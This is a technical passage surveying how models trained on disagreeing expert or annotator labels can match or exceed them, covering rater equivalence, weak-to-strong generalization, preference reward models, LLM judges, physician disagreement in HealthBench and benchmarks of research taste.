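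Lowering the sampling temperature changes this. As in temperature scaling, dividing the model's scores by a number below 1 makes the top answer more likely. In the artificial panel, a model trained on soft labels is right 65% of the time at a temperature of 1, 77% at 0.5 and 89% at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches a majority vote among all the experts in the training data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always giving its top answer.

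Researchers tested whether a model can outplay the people it learned from by training networks on records of online chess games. Each network saw games only by players up to a certain rating, and was given only the written list of moves, without a board or the rules. At a temperature near zero, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

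Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 made the network trained on the weakest players choose a strong chess program's top-ranked move 30% of the time, up from 23%. The average chance of winning, as estimated by the same program, rose by only about two percentage points, and most of the gain came from a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players blunder at critical moments but in different ways, so the good move is still the most common one.

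The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform. The variety of moves fell as the rating limit rose, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that many games share, mainly openings and endgames. Players of similar strength may also share more misunderstandings, which voting would preserve. Or a rating of about 1500 may be the limit for a network of this size that cannot see the board, since the two successful networks also reached about that level. Three networks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

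In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can surpass its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote short texts about invented people and places.

The term "skill denoising" refers to removing random errors, as in the chess experiment. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a small language model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

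Skill selection works when experts mostly judge cases in their own field. Suppose two doctors are each right 90% of the time in their own specialty and 50% of the time in the other's. On an even mix of cases, each is right 70% of the time. If each specialist supplies 80% of the verdicts in their own field, a verdict drawn at random is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. Even a model that samples its answers would then beat both doctors. Zhang and colleagues' proof excludes this case because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to label every case.

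In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, the model became almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their subjects. Keeping to their subjects can also overcome a mistake that most non-specialists share, because few non-specialists then write about the subject. A panel whose members all grade every case loses this advantage unless the dataset records who gave each verdict and developers know whom to trust.

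Skill generalization, which means combining facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could answer alone, proved harder. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Verdicts on single cases offer less opportunity to combine facts than text does.

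### How many experts is a model worth?

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, express a model's level as its "rater equivalence", the number of people whose combined opinion scores as well as the model does. The calculation needs several human labels per case:

1. Set aside one person's label on each case and score the model against it.
2. Combine the labels of k other people into a prediction and score that against the same label.
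3. Repeat this with many random draws and with different values of k.
4. Find the panel size at which the people's average score reaches the model's.

The result need not be a whole number. A value of 1.96 means a panel with two people on 96% of cases and one on the rest. The table shows results for three prediction methods published by others, scored by cross-entropy.

| Prediction method | Rater equivalence |
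|---|---|
| Classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 7.63 |
| Classifier for the credibility of news events | 0.48 |
| Reddit votes, used to predict which of two images people prefer | 2.39 |

The news classifier was less informative than asking one person about half the events. Reddit's votes were less informative than asking three people directly, although most images received hundreds or thousands of votes.

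Rater equivalence depends on how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated and how the panel's votes are combined. The Wikipedia classifier's figure was only 4.24 before the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, which hardly changed how it ranked the comments. To combine votes, Resnick and colleagues use other cases to estimate how the next person is likely to vote, given the votes so far. If they had used raw vote shares, Reddit's figure would have risen from 2.39 to 11.41. A single vote gives a share of 100%, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes that certainty whenever the next person disagrees. A high rater equivalence can therefore mean that the panel's votes were badly combined.

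A model's rater equivalence is infinite if no panel size matches its score. This happens in the artificial panel when the score is agreement with one further expert. The model that reports its top answer scores 71%, even though it is wrong on every misleading case, and majority votes approach that score as the panel grows but never reach it. The model that is always right scores 65%, which gives it a rater equivalence of about six, so this measure ranks it far below the first model.

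Rater equivalence is thus a good measure of how well a model predicts people's judgments, and Resnick and colleagues recommend it mainly for that purpose. Where there is a correct answer and an error does the same harm on easy and hard cases, they advise scoring against the truth, even if it is available only for a sample. Knowing how often the human labels are wrong would not be enough to correct a score based on them. If the labels are 90% accurate, a model that matches 90% of them might be perfect, or it might be only 80% accurate because it repeats all the human errors and adds as many of its own.

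### Weak supervisors and strong students

The same question arises when the labels come from a weaker model instead of a panel. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller models, then measured how far this closed the gap between the smaller model's performance and what the larger model would achieve with correct labels. For example, if the smaller model is 60% accurate and the larger one would reach 80% with correct labels, a larger model that reaches 70% with the smaller model's labels has recovered half the gap.

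Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but they usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The researchers also tried adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

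The students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes, particularly late in training. On the language tasks, stopping each run when true accuracy was highest would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. This isn't a practical remedy, because finding that moment requires correct labels.

The clearest evidence on which mistakes a student learns comes from Burns and colleagues, who varied the kind of error in the labels for a set of science questions while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was a simpler model that used some of the student's own features, the student could easily reproduce its mistakes and hardly improved on it. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of one such supervisor, the student removed those errors and ended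 up close to the supervisor's original accuracy. With the artificial panel, too, training removes independent errors and keeps the shared ones.

Later theory supports this division. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy and calibration that depend on its supervisor's, and warns that too much training fits the student to the supervisor's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows, in its own framework, that training on biased labels does not lead to the true answers. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out its teacher's noise, but that the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can learn. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

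However, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a student that learns linearly from several supervisors inherits only the errors it can represent, so it may avoid some of their systematic mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

In the artificial panel example, suppose the model's images are too coarse to show the speck but still show everything it needs for the diagnosis. The model cannot tell misleading cases from the others, so it learns the panel's average reaction over all cases. That average gives the right answer a probability of 0.65, so the model's top answer is always right. In practice, an image too coarse to show a speck would probably also hide a small haemorrhage, so blurring the photographs is not a general solution.

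Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabeled cases may not reveal which supervisors deserve more weight. They construct two situations with the same two supervisors, whose predictions are identical in both situations. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. Comparing predictions shows how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what error they share. Some correct labels can determine the weights. In their setting, the number of labels needed depends on how many choices the predictions leave open, which is always smaller than the number of supervisors, and not on how many features the student uses.

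### Raising the ceiling

To raise the ceiling, developers need labels that are right on cases where most of the panel is wrong. These can be outcomes, such as biopsy results, or verdicts from experts who have more information, such as a second photograph taken with a clean lens, the patient's history, or a colleague's explanation of why the red dot is dust. More care on ordinary cases would make each expert more accurate but would not raise the ceiling. If each expert in the artificial panel were right on 90% of ordinary cases instead of 70%, a single expert's overall accuracy would rise from 65% to 83%, but a model with unlimited data would stay at 90%. If better information instead raised each expert's accuracy on misleading cases from 20% to 55%, a single expert's overall accuracy would rise only to 68.5%, but the model would reach 100%.

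## Language models trained and graded on expert verdicts

Chatbots learn partly from the verdicts of annotators, who read a request with two possible answers and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these verdicts, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Annotators often disagree, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice as training the reward model on the majority's choice.

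The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(d). Here d is A's score minus B's, and σ is the logistic curve that Cheng and colleagues assumed for their labelers. If three of five annotators prefer A, the two targets give these losses:

- Majority label: −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows.
- Soft label: −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), which is lowest at d = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

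Treating each annotator's choice as a separate training example leads to the same best d as the soft label.

A reward model with one score per answer can't match every set of vote shares. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, a model that matches both shares has to predict that 69% prefer A to C, even if people are evenly split between A and C.

The next stage of training can also erase the disagreement recorded in the soft label. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by exp(d/β), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer and the reward model has learned the experts' 3–2 split in favor of A exactly. With β = 1, the chatbot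 writes A 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it writes A 98% of the time.

### One score or a distribution

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual verdicts behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

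Three of the researchers then judged why annotators had disagreed on 50 pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. They cited length in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. The three were guessing at other people's motives and agreed only moderately with each other, but their judgments suggest that much of the disagreement is about taste.

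The study compared training targets using reward models trained from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and tested on 500 pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicts. The AUC measures how well the model distinguishes pairs that strongly divided annotators from the other pairs, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model and target | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUC for splits, MultiPref | AUC for splits, HelpSteer2 |
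|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority label | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| One score, every vote | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, which answer won | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, strength of preference | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | 65.9% | not tested | 0.648 |

Training a one-score model on every vote slightly lowered accuracy and didn't help it recognize splits. It mainly made the model less confident overall. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average probability the model gave its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Zhang and colleagues do not report a calibration error, but the change probably moved the model's probabilities further from the votes on the first set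 of pairs. Bazaid and Zubiaga's soft labels had a similar effect on unanimous comments.

A one-score model cannot distinguish a tie from a split. Equal scores can mean that everyone finds the answers equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer each one. The models in the third and fourth rows instead give each answer a normal distribution of scores, with mean μ and standard deviation s. In the fourth row, a difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. If two answers have the same mean, their scores are independent, and s = 0.3 for both, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will strongly prefer either answer. With s = 2, it predicts that 14% will call a tie and 30% will strongly prefer each answer.

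This model was as accurate as the one trained on majority labels and better at finding splits, although an AUC of 0.615 is still low. Part of the benefit seems to come from asking annotators how strongly they feel, and not just from the spread. The model in the third row also has a spread, but it was much less accurate, and its earlier training method ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Vote shares omit both the strength of preferences and each expert's confidence.

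*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier method. It addresses "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. A wide spread in the predicted scores can reveal that something is missing. Developers can also use the predicted distribution to avoid answers that some people rate very badly, by training the chatbot on a low percentile of the scores instead of the mean.

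### Grading with a forced winner

Developers also use language models to compare chatbots, and these automated judges tend to pick a winner whether or not people agree on one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, a judge picked a winner on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of those where they disagreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A chatbot with a cautious refusal policy would therefore lose points, even if many people wanted that policy.

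Human graders cause a different problem, which Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) describe in *STABLEVAL*. If one vote decides the majority on some answers, leaving out a grader can reverse those verdicts and, when two systems have close scores, their ranking. Their method estimates each grader's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene's does, and gives each answer credit based on its estimated chance of being right. With five independent graders who are each right 70% of the time, a 3–2 vote in favor earns 0.70 of a point instead of a full point. If one of the three graders in favor drops out, the credit falls to 0.50, whereas a majority vote would need a tie-breaking rule.

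In simulations and on four sets of human judgments, their rankings were more stable than those from majority votes. But a ranking can stay the same whichever graders take part and still be wrong, for example if they all favor long answers.

### Doctors grading medical answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer health questions. It grades answers against written criteria, such as whether the chatbot asks for missing information when it should. A language model does the grading, so OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to check it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and the physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion.

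Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 94% of cases had only two graders, a disagreement is usually a 1–1 tie with no majority label. The soft label for a tie is 0.5, but two votes are weak evidence that opinion is evenly divided. The 22.5% rate could arise if, on each case, 87% of physicians would give the same verdict, or if 45% of cases divided physicians evenly and the rest were unanimous.

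Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to differences in physicians' leniency, 15.8% to differences between criteria, and the remaining 81.8% to the specific case. They treat this remainder as disagreement, but it also includes variation that physicians agree on, since some answers meet a criterion and others clearly do not. A 22.5% disagreement rate between two graders implies a variance of about 0.11 within cases, out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the variance.

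Even on this calculation, differences in leniency explain only about 4% of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Knowing which HealthBench physicians are strict would therefore do little to correct the labels. Among the EEG specialists, by contrast, most disagreement came from individual thresholds. The HealthBench physicians may still differ consistently on particular kinds of case, but none of them graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate such differences from momentary lapses.

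Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with disagreement. A separate group of physicians' verdicts had classified the uncertainty in some of the conversations:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

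Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling in the missing details could reduce disagreement. This is plausible, and Krause and colleagues' eye specialists also resolved many disputes by clarifying what they were judging. But the comparison uses different conversations, which may have had different criteria. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, so it may be hard to judge whether a chatbot should have asked a question. The three categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

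It was hard to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. A classifier using features such as answer length had an AUC of 0.58, and classifiers using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. Raghu and colleagues' model for retinal photographs had an AUC of 0.78. A more capable model might do better on HealthBench, but two votes per case make a noisy target.

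OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas describe physicians' disagreement as a ceiling on how well a grader can agree with them, which is the mistake that Richie and colleagues identified. A grader that always gave the more common verdict would agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another.

### Judging research proposals

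Medical criteria narrow what experts have to judge, but researchers comparing two proposals have to predict which project would work and decide how much it would matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety research proposals researchers prefer.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers took part, with four assigned to each question. They scored the proposals from 1 to 5 alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes two proposals as a pair only if one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs. Each label is that one researcher's preference rather than a majority or soft label, and the other person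 in the discussion may not have agreed with it.

To check the labels, the researchers compared them with scores from the two people who had not taken part in that discussion. Before the discussions, preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, strongly confident researchers matched others 68% of the time. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49% after discussion, so the discussions alone did not produce this improvement. Confidence was only slightly informative before the discussions, when strongly confident researchers matched others 59% of the time. Discussion may have helped people recognize which of their opinions were well founded, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

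On the final 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored between about 41% and the mid-50s. The margin of error was about ten points, so even Fable 5 was barely above chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

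The models may be able to judge research despite these low scores. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In the other 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. If Fable 5's overall score comes from the same runs, it matched only about four of these, far fewer than guessing would. Models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, but researchers had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

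They also used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement in transcripts of the discussions:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
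| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

These reasons call for different training targets. Discussion can correct a misreading or reveal earlier work, so an adjudicated label is better than a raw vote in those cases. An experiment could settle whether a technique generalizes. But if researchers weigh novelty differently, no experiment can show who is right, and the vote shares may be the best target available.

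A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. The researchers and the models might answer differently with more time and information. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason longer.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict a confident researcher's preference, not that the preferred projects turn out better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) makes the same distinction for a test that compares models' research ideas with the papers people later wrote, since an idea that nobody pursued might still have been good. Experts therefore also judged the unmatched ideas without knowing where they came from. They found the models' unmatched ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers.

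Experimental results can be used to test models without relying on experts' opinions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments for a separate coding program to run, and the score depended on how much computation the experiments needed to reach a given result. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This does not contradict the low scores on Baig and colleagues' test, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. But it shows that a model can outperform experts when experimental results are the reference standard.

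### Asking a model how people would vote

A language model can predict vote shares without special training if asked what percentage of annotators would say yes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2. Asking for a percentage predicted vote shares better than asking for the most likely verdict ten times and counting the answers, but the repeated question was better at predicting the majority label.

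They also compared ordinary chat models, which learn mainly from human preferences, with reasoning models. Reasoning models learn from problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding, and write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of yes votes on items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The averages cover five datasets and, for the language models, five model sizes.

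| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Chat model, asked to reason first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |
| ModernBERT, trained on vote shares | 0.156 | |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training on single correct answers makes models worse at predicting disagreement, while reasoning itself can help. The reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned before answering but, without examples, slightly better than chat models that answered immediately. All but the largest reasoning model had also learned by imitating a larger one's written reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

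This measure also favors answers near 50%. Every item in the table has a yes share between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 0.167, which is less than the average error of any of the language models. On randomly chosen items, where people agreed more often, reasoning models came closer to the vote shares than chat models in 62% of comparisons. Reasoning models seem to be more decisive in general, which helps on clear items but hurts on divided ones.

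Ni and colleagues found a possible reason in a sample of 40 items. The reasoning models usually focused on the written guidelines, as if every annotator would apply them the same way, whereas the chat models considered how people's backgrounds might affect their verdicts. Longer reasoning rarely brought a significant improvement.

A better test is to correlate a model's predicted disagreement with people's actual disagreement on randomly chosen items. For hate speech, the correlation was 0.55 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on thousands of vote shares, and 0.46 for the best language model. For the chatbot preferences, it was only 0.02 for DeBERTa and 0.23 for the best language model. People's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another may be too personal to infer from the text, or three to five votes per pair may be too few to show where people really disagree.

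*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders on texts from earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a human coder whose verdict had been held out fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some of that fall is inevitable, because one person's verdict is harder to predict when people disagree. But most models were also more likely to change their verdicts after small changes to the prompt when the text had divided people. Asking a model the same question in several ways could help identify texts that need more human votes, although it would miss any error that the models and the people share.
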